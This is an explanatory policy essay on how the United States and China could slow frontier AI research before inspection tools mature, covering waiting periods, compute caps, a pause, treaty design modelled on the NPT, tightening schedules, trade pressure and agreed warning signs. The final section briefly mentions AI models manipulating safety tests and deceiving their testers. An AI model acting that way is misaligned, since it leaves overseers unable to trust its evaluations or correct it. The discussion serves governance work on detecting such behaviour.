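Inspectors can already check some limits fairly well, but not the limit on AI research that prompted the July letter. A government that wants to start anyway has several options besides trusting its rival's word. It can limit its own companies first, sign an obligation and agree on the checks later, or accept a loose limit that tightens on fixed dates. It can also try to make the consequences of cheating so severe that weaker checks are enough.

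### Waiting periods and caps at home

The American government doesn't need foreign inspectors to limit American companies, because it can send in auditors with legal powers. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law that works this way. It would limit speed by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

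During the wait, the company's researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose that model lets them work twice as fast as they would without AI, and the new one three times as fast. In 90 days with the old model, they would do what takes 60 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back 30 days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the same work would take 18 days, and the wait would set them back 72 days. So a waiting period of fixed length slows a company more when AI is improving quickly.

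*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the best available estimate of the overall effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could make a series of modest upgrades and use each one immediately.

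In the Project's fast forecast, two more months would move full automation to the end of February 2028. The first power and network sensors might be ready just in time, but probably none of the other verification tools would be.

Anthropic has started a shorter version voluntarily. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the postponement could be a real commercial sacrifice. But in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three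 days, since the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A cap on research compute would slow companies more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research into more capable AI and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

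In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally have both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more lasting benefits. They also distinguish waiting periods that cover only a company's internal use of its model from those that cover outside use too. If only internal use were covered, a Chinese company could pay for access to a newly released American model and use it for research that its developer was not yet allowed to do.

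Both rules would start on a date set by law, without anyone having to declare a tool ready, so they could not keep being postponed in the way that a limit starting "when verification is adequate" could. But companies could evade both. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. So the Project wants companies to report how much compute they use for each purpose, and independent auditors to check the reports. The auditors would face some of the same difficulties as foreign inspectors, but they would not be working for a rival, and company staff could report violations to their own government without betraying it.

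### Pausing first and negotiating afterward

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so domestic limits would have to lead to an international deal. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to avoid losing. Meanwhile, Washington would look for ways to slow China down.

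*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that Washington could order a pause with essentially no further preparation. One simple stopgap is to make companies use all their compute to answer outside customers' requests, which leaves none for training. The government might then require at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results and so would gain little advantage over competitors by misusing that compute.

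The case for pausing first depends partly on how the Chinese government would react. In August, a Chinese state-affiliated account wanted proof that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has already met much of this condition. The U.S. government has held back some American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, but a pause would be much stronger proof that American companies would be bound.

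An American pause might still not persuade China to pause too. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI trustworthy without holding it back, as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but nothing in his remarks suggests that China would reciprocate.

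The main objection is that a pause gives up the American lead for nothing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume from a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. Timing is another problem. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period begins may gain no time when it matters, or even lose some. For example, companies might keep buying chips during the pause and then advance faster when it ended.

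Lifland and colleagues reply that a pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. Amodei opposes a pause but wants a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

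The most detailed defense is about compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

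Parrack's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a cap would reduce an American company's lead. Suppose the company cuts research from 64% of its compute to 15%, while its Chinese counterpart stays at 64%. The American company would then have 0.82 times as much research compute as its rival and work about 91% as fast. In a year, its lead would shrink by only about a month. The loss could be much larger if the Chinese company also copied or stole American work. Parrack says the lead can't be relied on anyway until American companies are better protected against spies, and a slower pace would give them time to arrange that protection.

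This argument supports a cap much better than a complete pause. If all American research stopped, a lead of about eight months might last eight months, or somewhat longer if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models. Lifland's plan would let research resume if China "seems determined" to race, but that is as much a matter of opinion as whether verification is adequate. Opponents of the pause could declare the talks a failure after a month, even if supporters were willing to keep hoping for a year. A date would help here too. Congress could order a six-month pause that would end automatically unless China had accepted its own limit by then.

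### Signing first and settling the checks later

Governments have done this before, with one of the most widely adopted arms control agreements. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but they had not agreed on who would inspect the Western European countries that already had their own inspectorate, Euratom.

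In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material, under agreements they would negotiate later. To prevent delay, the first countries to join had to start negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and finish within another 18 months. The treaty took effect in March 1970. A committee of IAEA members began work on a model agreement that June and finished it early the next year. They could work quickly because the agency had been inspecting reactors since the early 1960s.

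Some countries still waited for verification. West Germany signed in 1969 but said it would not ratify the treaty until the agency had reached an agreement with Euratom. The two organizations signed one in 1973, and West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975. It helped end the delay that West Germany was waiting for a particular document that everyone would recognize. Meanwhile, the treaty was in force for dozens of other countries.

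However, there was no penalty for missing the deadlines, and many countries missed them. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but had no inspection agreement in force until 1992. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a weapon in 2006.

The checks had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly verified material a country had declared. Iraq had accepted these inspections in the 1970s, yet it ran a large secret program to enrich uranium during the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, where some of the work took place, but they learned how big the program was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

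In response, the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that accept it report much more about their nuclear industries. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. Governments can refuse the protocol, but more than 140 have brought it into force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

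So the treaty operated for 27 years before inspectors had the powers to look for a program like Iraq's. It has still worked fairly well. In 1963 Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries relied on American protection or never wanted the bomb. But if governments had refused to sign until the checks were good enough to catch Iraq, they might have waited until the 1990s, and they would not have had Iraq's example to learn from.

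The slow improvement of nuclear inspections was tolerable because most countries need years to build a first weapon. An AI treaty could not count on that much time, because a country may need only months from the start of a violation to gain an advantage that others cannot counter. An AI limit would also have to restrict the two strongest countries themselves, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons and pressed everyone else to comply.

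Even so, negotiators could borrow the treaty's structure and shorten its deadlines. An AI limit might take effect on signature, with talks on access starting within 30 days and inspectors entering declared data centers within 90. There would have to be penalties for missing a deadline, or a reluctant government could delay inspections as North Korea did. MIRI's suggested path includes a milder version, in which the two leaders issue a declaration ruling out some uses of AI before research on verification begins.

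Signing first also requires an obligation that can be checked later. The non-proliferation treaty had an advantage here because inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material. Shih and colleagues examine how the United States and China could turn their aims for AI into similarly concrete claims. A promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is concrete enough, but signing a vaguer promise, such as one not to do dangerous research, would only put off the argument about what it means.

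### Limits that tighten on a schedule

An agreement could also start with a limit that inspectors can check now and tighten it as better tools pass agreed tests. felipecalerof recommends something similar, a brake that governments can adjust as they learn more. To prevent indefinite delay, the agreement would also need a default rule that takes effect on a fixed date if the tools have not passed by then.

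The hardest appointments would be to the body that sets the tests. That body would probably need equal numbers of American and Chinese engineers, who would have to write the tests before anyone knew the results. AI companies could advise but should not vote.

The size of a test matters as much as its difficulty. Suppose engineers stage 50 secret training runs and a tool passes if it exposes at least 45. A tool that catches 95% of violations would pass about 96% of the time, and one that catches only 80% would pass about 5% of the time, so a skeptical government could not plausibly dismiss a pass as luck. With only ten staged runs and a passing score of nine, the weaker tool would pass 38% of the time, and the government could reasonably attribute a pass to luck.

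The staged violations should come from red teams, groups of skilled people whose job is to defeat the tool. They would find weaknesses that the designers had missed, but a government's own red team might have mixed motives. A government that planned to cheat would hide its best trick, and one that wanted to delay might reveal a new trick the day before the test and demand that the engineers start again. Paying independent teams for every success would reduce the risk of hidden tricks. A deadline for submitting tricks would reduce the risk of delay, with later ones going into the next year's test.

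Joint experiments would give both governments evidence they had helped produce. American and Chinese engineers could build a verification tool together, install one copy in each country, and let each side try to fool the copy on its own territory. The joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 helped negotiators in a similar way. The trials would also show whether the tool had revealed anything it shouldn't, which is as likely to worry a government as whether it detects cheating.

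The schedule below is an illustration with invented dates and numbers. It assumes that a serious effort to build the tools starts in January 2027.

| Date | Test the tools must pass by then | Rule if they pass | Rule if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | None | No training run above 10²⁷ operations, and new models wait 60 days before they do AI research. Inspectors read job records. | The same |
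| 1 January 2029 | Sensors expose 45 of 50 staged training runs | The limit falls to 10²⁶. Sensors replace most reading of records. | The limit falls to 10²⁶. Inspectors keep reading records, and a quarter of all AI chips stay off. |
| 1 January 2031 | Re-running samples exposes 45 of 50 sets of false records | Research into more capable AI may use 15% of a country's compute. | It may use 5%. |

This schedule deliberately tightens the limit on each date whether or not the tools have passed, and makes the rules harsher if a test fails. If the limit tightened only after a pass, a government that disliked limits would want every test to fail. If an undecided test left the old rule in place, that government would benefit from every month of argument.

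The default reverses the incentive to delay. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and disputes the sensor test for six months after January 2029. Under the default, it has to keep 250,000 chips off during the dispute and obey the tighter limit. Without a default, the delay would have cost it nothing, but if each idle chip could earn $2 an hour, the country loses $360 million a month, or about $2.2 billion in all. Its own companies would therefore press it to let the test go ahead.

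But a default penalizes the stalling party only if that party is the one it hurts. In this example, both countries switch off a quarter of their chips. If Parrack's ratio is right, the United States would switch off nine chips for every one in China, so Beijing might be happy to stall. A government that wanted AI to stop altogether might also prefer the default. It would be fairer to apply the harsher rule only to a country that had failed in some obvious duty, such as providing a site for the trials by a set date. Outsiders can easily tell whether a country has done that, but not whether its technical objections are sincere.

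Sometimes verification will be late even though nobody is stalling. The schedule allows two years for the sensors, but Scher and Thiergart think they could take three. Both countries would then suffer for an engineering delay, and both would be tempted to change the date. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee until that November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings, and provided for automatic spending cuts if it failed. The committee failed, but the cuts started two months late, in March 2013, and Congress voted several times to soften them. The cuts were supposed to be too unpleasant for either party to accept, but the parties preferred them to a compromise. A default for AI should be one that both governments could tolerate for a year or two.

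The schedule also doesn't help if AI advances too fast for it. In the fast forecast, only the first row's rules are in force when companies automate their research. Negotiators who believed that forecast would have to put the strictest rules they could check in the first row, whatever they planned for later.

### Using pressure to get a deal

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein think the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal on pacing. A year and a half earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had argued that recent Chinese advances made cooperation more rational for the United States than racing.

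The threat of trade restrictions, for example on chips, could discourage a government from stalling, because it would lose trade while it did so. The threat would need a date, like the default in a schedule. After China had signed, Washington could keep threatening restrictions as a punishment for cheating.

But trade pressure still depends on checking, because American officials would have to find out whether China was complying before they knew whether to restrict its trade. Trade pressure can increase the penalty for getting caught. By the compliance formula, if a state would gain 100 from cheating undetected and inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed about 233 to deter it. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 1,900, and it is doubtful that any trade restriction could do that much harm.

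Pressure might even make checking more necessary. A government that signs to keep its exports flowing may comply only while someone is checking, whereas one that shares the fear of losing control of AI has its own reason to comply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government has little willingness to make or keep strong commitments on AI safety. If that is right, a trade threat could get China to sign without changing its behavior much.

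China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes how, in the fall of 2025, stalled trade talks were costing American farmers billions of dollars in soybean sales while China kept restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for many electronics and magnets. A U.S. threat to punish China is less believable when the punishment would also hurt the United States, particularly if China expects Washington to give in when prices rise before an election.

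China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student contest essay, adds that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their business ties there were too deep. It suggests that AI may be easier because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier. That supports aiming any penalty at those laboratories and their chips rather than at unrelated trade such as soybeans.

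Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* for keeping trade out of the talks altogether. Beijing already suspects that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back, and a threat to its trade would seem to confirm this. Beijing would be much less suspicious of a penalty that both countries wrote into the deal and that applied equally to American violations.

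### Agreed warning signs

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. They would not have to agree on how fast AI should move. The signs could include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. The limits would have to take effect before AI reached the dangerous capability itself.

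This may be easier for China to accept than a general slowdown. Gao wants rules for risky systems, and the Chinese account that set terms for the talks asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and ordinary competition. The Center for American Progress suggests the two governments start with a narrow definition of security threats and widen it later.

To avoid drift, the limits would have to take effect automatically when a warning sign appears. If the governments only promise to meet at that point, they will be negotiating the limit during an emergency, with one of them perhaps close to a breakthrough. The signs also need numerical thresholds, because otherwise a company could easily argue that one hadn't appeared. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so Wagman's first warning sign may already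 have appeared at one company, depending on how negotiators define "rapid growth".

Like trade pressure, this plan depends on checking. Wagman says that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice. Someone still has to notice the warning signs, and most of them appear first inside a company. A foreign government might see a new data center by satellite, but it would not see that a model had started to deceive its testers. A company that expected to have to stop might also avoid running the tests that would reveal the problem. The plan therefore needs evaluators with good access, but Wagman accepts that Amodei's evaluators inside companies would not be enough to reassure a rival country.

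The plan does reduce the checking needed before the signs appear, because there is no slowdown to enforce until then. Inspectors could concentrate on a few measurements at the leading companies. The risk is that they would then have to start enforcing a much stricter limit at short notice, when cheating would be most tempting.

Wagman worked on financial crime and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine them, but banks treat listed countries with more suspicion, which can be expensive for those countries. Countries that don't trust one another take part. But before the task force lists a country, experts from other governments examine its laws, visit it and question its officials.
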